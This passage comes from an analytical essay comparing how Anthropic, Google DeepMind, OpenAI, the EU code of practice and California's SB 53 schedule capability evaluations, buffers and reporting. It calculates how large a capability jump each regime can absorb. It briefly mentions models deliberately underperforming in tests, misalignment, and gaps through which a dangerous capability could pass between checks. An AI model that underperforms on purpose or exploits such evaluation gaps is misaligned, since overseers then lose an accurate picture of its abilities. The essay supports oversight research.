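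Outsiders can no longer calculate the remaining margin, but they can use figures in Version 2.0 to work out how large a margin the new schedule needs. To define a dramatic acceleration of AI progress, Anthropic estimated the normal pace between 2018 and 2024. Training compute grew about 4.2-fold a year, better algorithms added a factor of about 2.8, and post-training enhancements added a factor of roughly 3, which was an informal estimate. Multiplied together, these give about 35-fold a year.

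If post-training gains are worth threefold a year, they are worth 3^(1/4), or about 1.32-fold, in three months and 3^(1/2), or about 1.73-fold, in six. A new model could come close to both limits between one comprehensive assessment and the next, with just under four times the pretraining compute and nearly six months of post-training gains:

| | 2023 policy | Version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Compute step | 4x | 4x |
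| Time step | 3 months | 6 months |
| Post-training gains over the time step | 1.32x | 1.73x |
| Largest combined rise between checks | 5.3x | 6.9x |
| Stated buffer | 6x | None |
| Remaining margin | 1.14x | Unknown |

With the old buffer, the new interval would not have been safe. A model just below the alarm at *T*/6 could have reached 6.9*T*/6, about 1.15 times the threshold, by the next check. To keep the same 1.14-fold margin, the buffer would have had to be about 7.9-fold.

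These are worst cases, since the two limits are rarely reached at the same time. At the average pace, pretraining progress alone would take nearly seven months to reach fourfold, so the six-month limit would usually come first. The total rise over six months would be the square root of 35, or about 5.9-fold, just inside the old buffer. Over three months it would be 2.4-fold. If training and other improvements continue during the month of testing, the rise over seven months would be about eightfold.

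On paper, the first policy implied a sixfold bound on the capability jump it could absorb. In version 2.0, the bound is whatever distance the Capability Report establishes for a particular model. That could be far more than eightfold for a model that fails nearly every test, in which case Anthropic's approach would be safe. It could also be less than fourfold if the report is too optimistic, and a reader would have no figure to compare with the interval.

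Faster progress would make the time limit much riskier. Anthropic's acceleration threshold is a rise of about 1,000-fold in a year, or nearly 32-fold in six months. At that pace, the fourfold condition should trigger a check within about ten weeks, but only if the gains show up in the pretrained model. If most of the gains came from post-training, Anthropic would have to rely on the Responsible Scaling Officer to call for an early check.

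### The dispute over "routinely"

In *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, Stein-Perlman criticised the new timetable. Anthropic promised to assess its models "routinely" without saying how often. Stein-Perlman would have preferred Anthropic to commit to a comprehensive assessment at least every six months, and considered the new wording weaker than the old.

A member of Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team replied in the comments that the policy already required a comprehensive assessment every six months. Another commenter thought Anthropic had meant to set a deadline for starting the tests, because a deadline for finishing them is awkward when nobody knows how long they will take. Stein-Perlman agreed that Anthropic surely intended a six-month limit, but said the main problem was the vague wording, which made it harder to state what the company had promised.

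Stein-Perlman is right about the text. Six months of progress requires a comprehensive assessment, but only after a preliminary assessment finds that much progress. If Anthropic did preliminary assessments every two months and one fell just before the six-month mark, the comprehensive assessment might not begin until month eight or finish until month nine. At a growth rate of 35-fold a year, nine months allows a rise of more than fourteenfold. Anthropic's staff probably would not let this happen, since they had tested models that the rules did not cover. But a commitment is most useful when a company is under pressure to do less than it would like.

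Stein-Perlman agreed that a six-month interval was fine for the time being, but worried that once models were closer to the thresholds and improving faster, a company might rely on a test from several months earlier instead of testing the final version before release. Stein-Perlman also saw the case against requiring a test before every release, because the requirement would delay products and give the company a reason to rush.

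In the same discussion, Stein-Perlman rejected Anthropic's claim that "the risk of substantial under-elicitation is low", because the company had admitted to leaving out basic techniques. The staff member conceded that under-elicitation had been significant, but said the models were too far from the thresholds for it to make much difference. Stein-Perlman had already accepted that the models were far from the thresholds.

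The reply is convincing for a model like Opus, because a model so dependent on hints is clearly some way from being an expert attacker, even without a precise measurement. It is less convincing for models closer to that level, because Anthropic had just said that it could not measure the distance precisely. By May 2025, Anthropic was reporting that determining a model's status took longer as models approached the thresholds.

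### Did the policy lose its precision?

A reader copied into the same discussion a broader complaint from SaferAI, a nonprofit that assesses how AI companies manage risk. SaferAI said that Anthropic had replaced precise definitions with descriptions, and was in effect asking people to "trust us to handle it appropriately". It gave the example of autonomy, where the 2023 policy set the threshold at a 50 percent success rate on listed tasks, while the new one refers to automating the work of an entry-level researcher. SaferAI thought this would make it easy to shift the threshold as models improved. It had expected the policy to become more specific as the technology and the company's methods matured.

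One response was that the old policy had never been that precise. Its tasks were placeholders, and even close readers disagreed about what the 50 percent mark meant. The new threshold also includes a number, the 1,000-fold rise in a year, although it would be hard to measure. SaferAI therefore overstated what had been lost in the definition of danger. The ability to do a researcher's job is also closer to what people worry about than a score on five tasks.

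SaferAI's complaint is much stronger when applied to the margin. The sixfold buffer was a guess, but outsiders could compare it with the interval and see that the design left little room. They could also check whether Anthropic had met it, and the company's own review found that it had fallen short in one field. Nobody could report the same lapse under version 2.0, because "sufficiently far" has no minimum.

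Outside reviewers could make up for some of this. Anthropic promised to publish summaries of its Capability Reports, consult outside experts and commission a review about once a year. But that review would check whether Anthropic had followed its procedures, not whether its conclusions were right. Stein-Perlman argued that a policy which leaves so much to the chief executive and one officer needs strong outside auditing. An Anthropic employee replied that no organisation could yet carry out such an audit. Someone from METR partly disagreed, saying that METR had limited staff but was held back more by how much access and information companies were willing to share.

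### Versions 2.1 and 2.2

Anthropic revised the policy twice more in the spring of 2025 without changing the fourfold step, the six-month limit or the forecasts.

Version 2.1, which took effect on 31 March 2025, added higher thresholds. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) distinguishes a model that helps people with basic technical training to make a weapon of mass destruction from one that substantially helps a moderately resourced state programme. It also splits an earlier threshold in two, separating automating an entry-level researcher's work from dramatically speeding up AI progress. The higher threshold in each pair calls for stronger security.

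When a field has two thresholds, the distance between them also matters. If a model needs ten times as much effective compute to get from the first to the second, a fourfold step will normally give Anthropic at least one check in between. If it needs only three times as much, a model could pass both thresholds in a single interval, and the company would need both sets of safeguards at once. Anthropic did not estimate either distance, but it committed to reconsidering its thresholds whenever it moved to a new set of safeguards.

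Version 2.2 followed on 14 May. It no longer required ASL-3 security to stop sophisticated insiders with access to the systems that process model weights. The timing rules stayed the same, but a model that overshot the ASL-3 threshold would now have somewhat less protection against theft by Anthropic's own staff.

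## 2025: checks tied to releases, alert levels and legal safety margins

Anthropic kept its fourfold step through the spring of 2025, but by then no other main developer had one. Google DeepMind dropped its sixfold and three-month figures in February, and OpenAI dropped its rule about doublings in April. Instead, both tied their checks to new releases and to signs of unusual improvement. Later that year, a European code of practice and a Californian law added their own timing rules.

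### Google DeepMind defines the alarm by the next check

In version 2.0 of its framework, published on 4 February 2025, Google DeepMind said it intended to test its most powerful models "regularly". It would also test any of them that might show an "exceptional increase in capabilities" over earlier models. It defined neither term.

The company now called its warning level an alert threshold, meaning a test result showing that a model may reach a Critical Capability Level before the next round of tests. This definition kept the logic of the first version but dropped the numbers.

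Let *T* again be the effective compute at which a model reaches the capability threshold, and let *r* be the factor by which testers expect effective compute to rise before the next round. The alert threshold must then be at *T*/*r* or lower. If testers expect a fourfold rise and set the alert threshold at *T*/4, a model just below it will still be just below *T* at the next round. If effective compute rises fivefold instead, the model will be at about 1.25*T*. The design therefore tolerates the expected rise plus any extra margin testers allow, but the framework gives no figure for either, so outsiders cannot calculate the tolerable jump.

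Testers can adapt an alarm defined this way to the testing schedule and the field. A sixfold buffer is larger than a developer needs if it tests every month, but far too small if it tests once a year. To set the alarm correctly, testers need to know roughly when the next round will be, and "regularly" does not specify that.

Version 3.0, which applied from 22 September 2025 until version 3.1 replaced it in 2026, is more specific. Google DeepMind promised a risk assessment for the first external release of each new frontier model, and another for any later version with meaningful new capabilities or a "material increase in performance". To detect such changes, the company runs general tests of skills such as coding and reasoning, for example at the end of a pretraining or post-training run.

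This should catch gains that a compute schedule would miss. A model that improves through reasoning training, with little extra compute, would score higher on the general tests and so trigger an assessment. Google DeepMind explained that a material change may undermine the earlier case for accepting a model's risks. That suggests it compares each version with the last one it assessed, so several small gains should eventually count as a large one.

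However, releases come at irregular intervals. At Anthropic's estimate of normal progress, about 35-fold a year, capability rises 3.3-fold in four months and almost 11-fold in eight. If testers set an alert threshold for a four-month gap and the company then releases its next model four months late, that model could pass the danger threshold long before its release assessment. The general tests might reveal this earlier, but under the framework, the end of a training run only "may" trigger them.

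A model that Google never releases would not trigger the first-release assessment. Google said it also carries out parts of its risk assessment at various points in development. Before large-scale internal use of any model that has reached one of its thresholds for AI research, it requires a safety case, a reasoned argument that the risks are acceptable. But this requirement takes effect only after someone has found that the model reached the threshold.

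### Who would notice that the buffer was too small?

Both versions let Google DeepMind test more often or move the alert threshold "if the rate of progress suggests our safety buffer is no longer adequate". This is useful because any fixed buffer will eventually be wrong. The company didn't name anyone responsible for making these changes.

Under version 2.0, an internal AGI Safety Council periodically reviews how the company is carrying out the framework. Version 3.0 calls for a review of the whole framework at least once a year, or sooner if there are reasonable grounds to think it inadequate. The reviewers can draw on test results, outside research and information from other companies. The testing team would probably notice any inadequacy first, because it has the scores from each round of tests.

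Those scores show a change of pace only after it has happened, so the clause protects against gradual acceleration much better than against sudden acceleration. Two rounds of tests give one measured rise, and testers need a third round to see whether the rise is growing. Suppose the buffer is sixfold and successive intervals bring fourfold, 4.5-fold and fivefold rises. The testers can see the trend and lower the alert threshold in time. Now suppose the rises are fourfold, fourfold and eightfold. A model that was just under the alert threshold of *T*/6 before the third rise is at 1.33*T* by the next check, and only then do the testers learn that the buffer was too small.

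For AI research, version 3.0 allows Google DeepMind to base the alert threshold on how much its own research is speeding up, instead of on test scores. Tests for weapons or hacking have to be conservative, because outsiders might work harder than the testers to draw out a model's ability. But the company does not expect any other group to put much more effort into AI research than it does, so its own experience should be a fair guide. This data is also the most useful for judging the buffer, because faster research shortens the time to every other threshold.

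But the threshold itself became harder to anticipate. Version 2.0 covers a model that "can or has been used" to speed up AI progress substantially, and gives a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace as an example. Version 3.0 drops this figure and requires that the model has "been used" to cause the acceleration, which testers can confirm only afterwards. If they need three months to confirm that progress has doubled, models will improve about 5.9-fold in that time, compared with 2.4-fold at the original pace. However, Google DeepMind also considers whether a model "will meet" a threshold, which gives it grounds to act before the acceleration is complete.

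### OpenAI drops the doubling rule

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its second version, took a similar approach on 15 April. It covers any new or updated deployment with a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold whose risks OpenAI has not already addressed. OpenAI gives four examples:

- every frontier model that it plans to release
- any AI agent that substantially extends the frontier of capability, including important agents that only its own staff use
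- any significant change in how it offers an existing model, such as letting customers fine-tune it, that makes the earlier reports out of date
- any minor update or distilled model (one trained to imitate another, usually larger, model) with an unexpectedly large gain in capability

OpenAI will also pick a point during development to test a model if its forecasts suggest that the model could pose a severe risk before release. Its Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, decides unclear cases.

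OpenAI has removed the old rule requiring a test at every doubling of effective compute, along with the monthly reports and the trigger for major algorithmic breakthroughs. Its change log lists twelve key changes but none of these removals. The log does include the removal of the "low" and "medium" risk levels, because they had played no practical part in the work. The medium level had, however, given outsiders a rough sign that a model was moving towards high.

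OpenAI's reason for changing its methods also counts against relying on doublings. The company said it could now release better models more often, because advances in reasoning bring new capabilities "without as much training as the previous paradigm". In its announcement of the new version, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI added that improvements sometimes came without any major new training run. This matches Epoch AI's estimates for reasoning models.

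So a compute trigger was no longer enough, but OpenAI could have kept it alongside the new ones. It still suits a single, much larger training run. In the earlier example of a 100-day run that uses ten times the compute of the last tested model, the doubling rule would have triggered three checks before the run ended. Under version 2, there might be none unless a forecast prompted one.

The fourth trigger is difficult for a different reason, because OpenAI can't know that a minor update produced an unexpectedly large gain until it measures the update. The trigger therefore depends on low-effort tests that the company runs even when it expects to find nothing.

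### Quick tests and deep dives

OpenAI split its testing into two kinds to keep up with more frequent releases. Scalable evaluations are automated tests, each with an "indicative threshold", a score the company sets in advance. OpenAI must run the full set on every model the framework covers before releasing it. Deep dives are slower and can include attacks on the model by human experts, biology laboratory studies and tests by independent evaluators.

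The automated results go to the Safety Advisory Group in a Capabilities Report. The group can conclude that the model has crossed a threshold or that it hasn't, or it can order a deep dive. OpenAI also planned periodic deep dives to confirm that the automated tests were measuring the right thing.

OpenAI runs the automated tests frequently and uses deep dives to check whether those tests are still accurate. The combination works if the tests stay accurate between deep dives, which is doubtful when the way models improve is changing. The same score may indicate a different level of danger in the next generation, for example if the newer model is much better at planning but knows no more biology. OpenAI did not specify how many releases could pass between deep dives.

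An indicative threshold also differs from Google DeepMind's alert threshold, which marks the score at which a model may reach the capability threshold before the next test. An indicative threshold marks the score at which a model "may have reached" it already. Read literally, OpenAI's definition includes no planned buffer. The word "may" leaves some room for caution, and OpenAI promised to start work on safeguards once a model appeared likely to cross a threshold. But it also wanted tests with high precision, meaning few false alarms, and an indicative threshold set well below the danger level will often flag models that aren't yet dangerous.

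OpenAI's testers use the most capable settings, the best available tools and a version of the model that almost never refuses. OpenAI treats the result as a lower bound on what people may later get from the model. If it finds a model deliberately underperforming in tests, it may rely on a cautious upper estimate of the model's true ability. Whether testers also fine-tune the model depends on the access OpenAI expects people to have, and OpenAI gives the example of a model whose weights it plans to release. The tests might understate the danger from stolen weights, because a thief could also fine-tune a model that OpenAI never planned to release that way.

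### High limits release, Critical limits development

OpenAI kept two capability thresholds. A model reaches High if it significantly increases the risk of severe harm through an existing route, for example by helping people with basic technical training make a known biological weapon. It reaches Critical if it could open a new route to severe harm, for example by designing a dangerous new pathogen or carrying out a whole weapons project without human help.

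OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards before it releases a High model. For a Critical model, it also needs them during development, even if it never plans to release the model. OpenAI had not yet specified the safeguards for Critical models, so the interim rule was to halt further development.

Security is an exception to this division, because a High model already needs it during development. The specific guidelines for High models vary by field:

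| Field | During development | Before large-scale internal use | Before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | High-level security | No specific rule | Safeguards against misuse |
| Cybersecurity | High-level security | Safeguards against a misaligned model | Safeguards against misuse |
| AI self-improvement | High-level security | No specific rule | No specific rule beyond security |

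For misuse through OpenAI's own service, this design can absorb any jump that stays below Critical, as long as the tests before release are accurate. Suppose OpenAI's last model was far below High and its next one is far above High but still below Critical. The tests should reveal this in time for OpenAI to stop customers from misusing the model.

Theft is harder to handle. If a model crosses High on day 60 of a 90-day training run and the tests finish two weeks after the run ends, its weights may have had too little protection for 44 days. OpenAI can avoid this gap by putting High-level security in place early and keeping it for every later model.

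A jump to Critical is much more dangerous, because the test has to come before the model is complete. OpenAI would schedule that test only if its forecasts justified it, so a wrong forecast could mean the test never happens. Pimpale and colleagues' forecast for hacking ability has a range of three years, which shows how uncertain such predictions can be. We can't calculate a tolerable jump, because the framework sets neither a fixed interval between tests nor a distance between the two thresholds.

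For AI self-improvement, OpenAI defined Critical in two ways. One, which it called a leading indicator, is a superhuman research agent. The other, a lagging indicator, is a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 (for example, four weeks for a step like the one from OpenAI's o1 to o3), sustained for several months. Three months at that pace would produce about three generations of models before anyone could confirm that the threshold had been crossed. Early warning would therefore have to come from the leading indicator, with the lagging one as a useful backstop.

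### Anthropic switches on safeguards it may not need

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model under its ASL-3 safeguards. Anthropic said at the time that it had not yet determined whether the model required them. Under its policy, failing to show that the model was far enough below the threshold was enough reason to apply them.

Anthropic later explained that its models had improved so much on its tests that it could no longer confidently rule out their giving people with a basic scientific education meaningful help with weapons. In TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, the company's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, said the model was "close enough that we can't rule it out".

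In 2023 Anthropic planned to act when a model reached a set score, which was supposed to be a factor of six below the dangerous level, *T*. The new rule depends on how uncertain the testers are. Suppose their best estimate puts a model at *T*/4. If they trust that estimate to within a factor of three, the model could be at 0.75*T* at most, and they can rule out the danger. If they trust it only to within a factor of five, the model could be at 1.25*T*, and Anthropic applies the safeguards.

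The buffer is now as wide as the testers' uncertainty, so it shrinks as tests improve, unlike a fixed sixfold buffer. Testers also have to allow for progress before the next assessment. With threefold uncertainty and a fourfold rise expected by then, they could clear a model only if their estimate was below *T*/12.

Anthropic did not state its uncertainty as a factor or say how confident it had to be before ruling out a danger. Two careful teams could therefore disagree about the same results if one accepted 90 percent confidence and the other required 99. The tolerable capability jump depends on what size of jump testers can justify for a particular model, and outsiders cannot calculate it from the policy.

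A rule like this will sometimes impose safeguards on a harmless model. Anthropic also had to start building them early. According to its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not require them, but the company saw a growing risk that its next models would. TechRepublic's *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* reports that Anthropic restricted the data leaving its network to make the weights harder to steal. Such controls can slow ordinary work, and filters against weapons questions may also block some legitimate scientists. To limit this blocking, Anthropic aimed its usage restrictions at a narrow set of weapons-related tasks. TIME reported that Anthropic could also lower the protections if further tests cleared the model.

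These drawbacks are far smaller than those of a false alarm under the 2023 policy, which would have stopped training if the safeguards weren't ready. When safeguards are ready, a company can much more easily act on weak evidence, and so accept an early alarm.

That advantage depends on the next set of safeguards existing. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that Anthropic had promised in 2023 to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. The company said it had ruled out the need for ASL-4 for Claude Opus 4, but its policy had no public definition of that level. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that the October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked.

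The policy described a higher weapons threshold, substantial help to a state programme, so readers had some idea of what Anthropic needed to rule out. But if a later model came too close to that threshold, the company might not have safeguards ready, and would again have to choose between pausing and accepting an uncomfortable amount of risk.

### The European code requires a margin but sets no number

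The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary guide to complying with part of the AI Act. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), published on 10 July, reports that thirteen independent experts wrote the code with input from more than 1,000 interested parties. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that developers may show compliance in other ways. The underlying rules took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's power to enforce them began a year later. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggested that the code's safety chapter might indicate what people outside Europe would come to expect of developers.

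The chapter, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces as *Safety & Security Chapter*, covers only the most advanced models. It was written on the assumption that between 5 and 15 companies would fall under it. Signatories must run quick tests throughout a model's life at "appropriate trigger points". These can be based on, for example, time, training compute, stage of development or inference compute (the computing a model uses when it answers). Each company chooses its own triggers but must describe and justify them.

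Inference compute is a valuable addition, because a schedule based on training compute misses any gain from longer thinking.

Companies must also divide each major risk into measurable tiers based on capability, including "at least one systemic risk tier that has not been reached". Without one, a company could pass all its thresholds and have nothing left to test for. Each company must estimate when it will first have a model beyond the highest tier its models have reached, giving either a range of dates or a set of probabilities.

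These estimates can be used to check whether a company tests often enough. Suppose a company sees a 10 percent chance of reaching the next tier within four months and a 50 percent chance within nine. If its next thorough assessment is six months away, it accepts more than a 10 percent chance of overshoot unless it runs a quick test sooner. A regulator could reasonably ask for a trigger point before month four.

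When a company decides whether a risk is acceptable, it must include a safety margin that is "appropriate for the systemic risk". The margin has to allow for three kinds of uncertainty:

- the sources of risk, for example if a model's capabilities improve after the assessment
- the assessment itself, for example if testers failed to draw out the model's full ability or similar assessments have proved inaccurate
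- the safeguards, for example if someone gets round them or switches them off

The first two match the later gains and weak elicitation that used up Anthropic's old buffer. Adding past accuracy is helpful because a company that forecast a threefold rise before its last check and then found a sixfold one should allow for at least a twofold error next time. The third makes the margin depend on harm as well as capability, so a company with strong safeguards might justify a smaller distance from the next tier.

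A company must complete a full assessment before putting a model on the EU market, and again if something materially undermines the case for accepting the model's risks. If the company deliberately changes a model, for example by training it further or adding tools, it must finish the new assessment before offering the changed version. It must also update its report on each of its most capable models at least every six months, unless the model hasn't changed, a more capable one will follow within a month, or the model is at least as safe as one already judged safe.

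At 35-fold a year, what developers can build grows about 5.9-fold in six months. The six-month rule applies to models already on the market and would be very loose as the only check on models in training, so the company's own trigger points have to cover models not yet released.

The code does not specify the size of the margin or of the gap between triggers, so it does not imply any particular tolerable jump. The EU's AI Office may still be able to work one out for an individual company, because signatories must give it their complete frameworks and a report on each model, with details of the margins and the conditions under which their reasoning would fail. The public gets only summaries, where necessary. The AI Office could do the kind of calculation that anyone could do from Anthropic's first policy if a company gives its margins and triggers as numbers, but would have to ask for more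 detail if the company describes them only in words.

### California sets a reporting interval for internal use

California's Senate Bill 53, a 2025 law, covers models that a developer uses internally. According to the text METR quotes, a large developer that assesses whether its own use of its models could cause a catastrophe must send a summary of the results to the state's emergency services agency every three months. The developer may instead choose "another reasonable schedule" and notify the agency in writing.

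At the same rate of progress, three months allows a rise of about 2.4-fold, less than half the six-month figure. But the provision sets how often a company must report its assessments, not how often it must test its models. It also has no warning level or margin, so it doesn't limit how far capability may rise between tests. A quarterly report could also describe an assessment that was several weeks old.

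## February to July 2026: calendar reports and measures of the rate of progress

California's law sets a schedule for reporting and leaves the timing of tests to the developer. Anthropic took a similar approach in version 3.0 of its policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. The company dropped its fourfold compute step and its six-month testing rule, and promised instead to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. It had revised the policy four more times by 8 July. Google DeepMind and OpenAI also published new documents that spring, and neither brought back a compute step.

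### What Anthropic has to publish, and when

A Risk Report explains what Anthropic's models can do, how the company protects them and how much danger remains. Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's framework, the July revision, each report describes the situation on a coverage date up to 30 days before publication. It covers every public model, and any model in internal use that the company has found could pose significantly greater risks than the models in earlier reports. The greater risks must come from automating AI research or from misalignment, meaning that the model pursues goals its developers did not intend. The report always covers a model that does large-scale, fully autonomous research for the company.

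Anthropic introduced the coverage date in July. Before that, a report had to cover the models that were public on the day it came out. Anthropic said the change would spare its staff from having to add very recent developments at short notice.

Between reports, Anthropic must publish a separate analysis of a single model in two situations:

- when it releases a model that it judges significantly more capable than every model whose main risks it has already analysed in public
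- within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks, from misalignment or automated research, than any it has analysed in public

System cards, which describe a model's test results and safeguards, still accompany releases, but Anthropic noted in version 3.0 that Risk Reports would not come out with each new model.

Version 3.4 has no compute step, and the old fourfold step and sixfold buffer appear only in its list of past changes. Each Risk Report must include test results for the models it covers, but the policy does not limit how old those results may be or how much time may pass between rounds of tests.

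"Significantly more capable" has no definition either. Small gains should still add up, because Anthropic has to compare each new model with models it has already analysed in public. If it released three slightly better models in a row without analysing any of them, it would have to compare the third with the last model it did analyse.

For internal models, the 30 days start when Anthropic concludes that a model poses significantly greater risks, not when staff start using it. If employees begin using a new model in January and Anthropic reaches that conclusion in March, the public analysis might not appear until April. In the next Risk Report, Anthropic must then discuss whether its decision to use the model internally still seems reasonable.

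Under the earlier versions, Anthropic needed stronger safeguards before it could continue after crossing a threshold. Now it must discuss in a Risk Report whether it has crossed the threshold, whether it meets the safeguards it recommends for the whole industry, and why the benefits justify the remaining risk. If a decision to go ahead relies heavily on a comparison with the risks from other companies' models, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. An early warning still helps Anthropic prepare safeguards, but Anthropic no longer breaks a commitment if the warning comes too late to have them ready.

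### A threshold defined by the pace of progress

Most capability thresholds describe something a model can do, such as helping a novice make a weapon, but Anthropic's threshold for automated research now depends partly on how fast AI as a whole is improving. In version 3.0, a model reached this threshold if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one. Anthropic had earlier estimated that pace at about 35-fold a year, so the threshold works out to roughly 1,200-fold in a year, close to the 1,000-fold figure in version 2.0.

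Anthropic found that readers could take this definition in two ways, as a doubling of progress in AI capabilities or as a doubling of researchers' productivity. It meant the first, which is harder to reach, because twice as much research effort does not necessarily bring twice as much progress. In version 3.1, which took effect on 2 April, Anthropic said it would consider the threshold met in either of these cases:

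- Its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five.
- It observes or expects progress at twice the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and the automation of research could plausibly explain much of the difference.

The July revision made the pace condition harder to meet. Progress must now also be twice as fast as the fastest progress Anthropic has observed over at least three generations of models without significant help from AI.

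Suppose effective compute once grew ninefold a year with little help from AI. Then chips become scarce, and growth would fall to threefold a year without AI tools, but the tools keep it at ninefold. Progress is now twice as fast as it would be without them, since two years of threefold growth also make ninefold. This could have met the pace condition under the April wording, but it does not under the July wording, which also requires growth to reach double the old ninefold rate.

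Anthropic said it wanted the threshold to mark the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the building of better AI systems. If the overall pace is constant or slowing, there may be a strong argument that it will stay that way, with help from AI continuing to offset the slowdown elsewhere. The company conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

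Leaving out cases where the pace stays steady is reasonable for spacing checks, because if effective compute still grows ninefold a year, a six-month gap allows the same rise as before. But a steady overall rate can hide how much the company has come to depend on AI. In the example, if the chip shortage ended and AI tools kept doubling the pace, growth would jump from ninefold to 81-fold a year, with no earlier sign in the overall rate.

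Nobody can observe the rate without AI, so Anthropic also has to estimate what its researchers would have achieved without their tools. Different estimates could put the company on different sides of the threshold. But Anthropic can act on a doubling that it expects, which could give earlier warning than Google DeepMind's corresponding threshold. That threshold requires that a model "has been used" to bring about the acceleration.

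### Turning months into effective compute

Anthropic illustrates double the rate with an example in which compute grows threefold in a year and better algorithms add another threefold, for a ninefold "effective scaleup". At double the rate, one year brings two years' worth of growth, which is 9 × 9, or 81-fold.

The same figures can be used to estimate how much progress occurs between two reports. If effective compute grows by a factor of *g* each year, it grows by a factor of *g*^(*m*/12) in *m* months. The table also includes Anthropic's 35-fold estimate from 2024, which is higher than the illustration mainly because it counts post-training enhancements.

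| Gap | At 9x a year | At 35x a year | At 81x a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 1.2x | 1.3x | 1.4x |
| 3 months | 1.7x | 2.4x | 3x |
| 6 months | 3x | 5.9x | 9x |
| 6 months plus 30 days | 3.6x | 7.9x | 13x |

The last row includes the delay between a report's coverage date and its publication. If Anthropic publishes a report describing its models as they stood 30 days earlier, and publishes the next one six months later, the information in the first report will be about seven months old by then.

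If effective compute grows ninefold a year, reporting every six months is stricter than the old compute step, because a fourfold rise takes about seven and a half months. A model just under the old alarm at *T*/6 would be at *T*/2 six months later, leaving a twofold margin, compared with 1.5-fold under the first policy.

At 81-fold a year, the same model would be past the threshold after six months, at 1.5*T*. Even with perfect tests, reports would have to come at least every 4.9 months to stay within a sixfold buffer. Reports every three months would leave a twofold margin, so only the short end of Anthropic's range would be frequent enough for a doubled pace. The company still keeps the whole range even after it reaches the threshold for automated research.

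Checks triggered by a fixed increase in compute happen more often when compute grows faster. When growth rises from ninefold to 81-fold a year, a fourfold step takes 3.8 months instead of 7.6. Calendar checks stay the same time apart, so they allow the largest jumps when progress is fastest. Their advantage is that they also cover gains that need hardly any extra compute, such as those from better tools or longer reasoning.

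The comparison favors the new policy in one respect, because the old rule required tests, even in the middle of a training run, while the new schedule sets dates for publication. A Risk Report covers models that the public or Anthropic's staff are already using, so a model could pass a threshold during training and appear in no report until people began to use it. The new policy also has no stated buffer to compare with the gaps in the table. Applying the old sixfold figure shows what would have happened if Anthropic had kept it, not how far its current models are from a threshold.

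In another respect the comparison is too harsh, because Anthropic also publishes system cards. A company that releases a new model every two months and tests each one has much shorter gaps between tests than between Risk Reports. The growth rates spread progress evenly over the year, but users receive it in steps, and one new model can bring half a year's gains in a day. For a jump that large, the analysis at release matters more than the date of the next report.

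### Why Anthropic gave up fixed levels

Anthropic wrote in its February announcement that fixed capability levels had proved far more ambiguous than it expected. Biology was its main example. Its models pass most of the tests that staff can run quickly, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. But those tests are too weak to show that it is high.

The company supported an extensive laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because such studies take so long that stronger models exist by the time they finish. That delay is a serious problem for any testing schedule. With growth of 35-fold a year, effective compute rises fourfold in under five months. If a trial takes longer than that, the next round of testing would be due under the old fourfold rule before the trial's results had arrived.

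AI research raised a similar difficulty. Two weeks before version 3.0 took effect, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. It added that ruling this out was becoming harder and relied on more subjective judgement than it would like. It still published a report on the model's sabotage risks, as it had promised to do for models clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. Risk Reports extend this practice. A full account of the evidence is more informative than a verdict when testers can't tell whether a model has crossed a threshold.

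Anthropic's other main argument is that the overall danger depends on every developer, so if a careful company paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Some safeguards may also be beyond any single company. Anthropic cites a report in which the research organisation RAND found that meeting its own highest standard for protecting model weights was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies.

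The policy therefore separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. It keeps the ASL-3 protections but no longer lists the controls that more capable future models would need, because Anthropic found such lists "overly rigid". It instead calls for a strong argument that the remaining risk is low. A new Frontier Safety Roadmap sets goals for improving safeguards. Anthropic will publicly grade its own progress toward these goals but does not treat them as hard commitments.

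A further argument concerns incentives. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a post for the research organisation GovAI, that declaring that a model had reached one of the higher thresholds could have forced the company to adopt very costly safeguards or even pause. The company therefore had a reason not to make that declaration. The same pressure would give staff who estimate the remaining margin a reason to believe it was larger. They may find it easier to be candid if less depends on what they conclude.

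### What the change gave up

Williams and Freund reacted badly to the new policy at first, mainly because Anthropic had dropped its commitment to pause. They expect the change to make the company more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They argue that a report that finds the risk unacceptably high and justifies a release anyway will not cause the same reaction as a pause, which would have been a credible signal of danger.

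They were less worried than some other critics, partly because they had already doubted that Anthropic would really pause. The old policy also let the company lower its safeguards if competitors lacked similar ones. Others complained that Anthropic had let the commitment look more binding than it was, and some lost trust in its promises. Williams and Freund eventually came to a more positive view. They would rather a company admit its limits than leave promises in place that it won't keep. They welcomed the reporting on internal models and the published reasons for going ahead with a model, which no other leading developer gave in a structured way.

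Anthropic still promises to delay development if it has or is about to have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it. It would hold back development as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The company says it often will not have enough information to judge whether it has such a lead.

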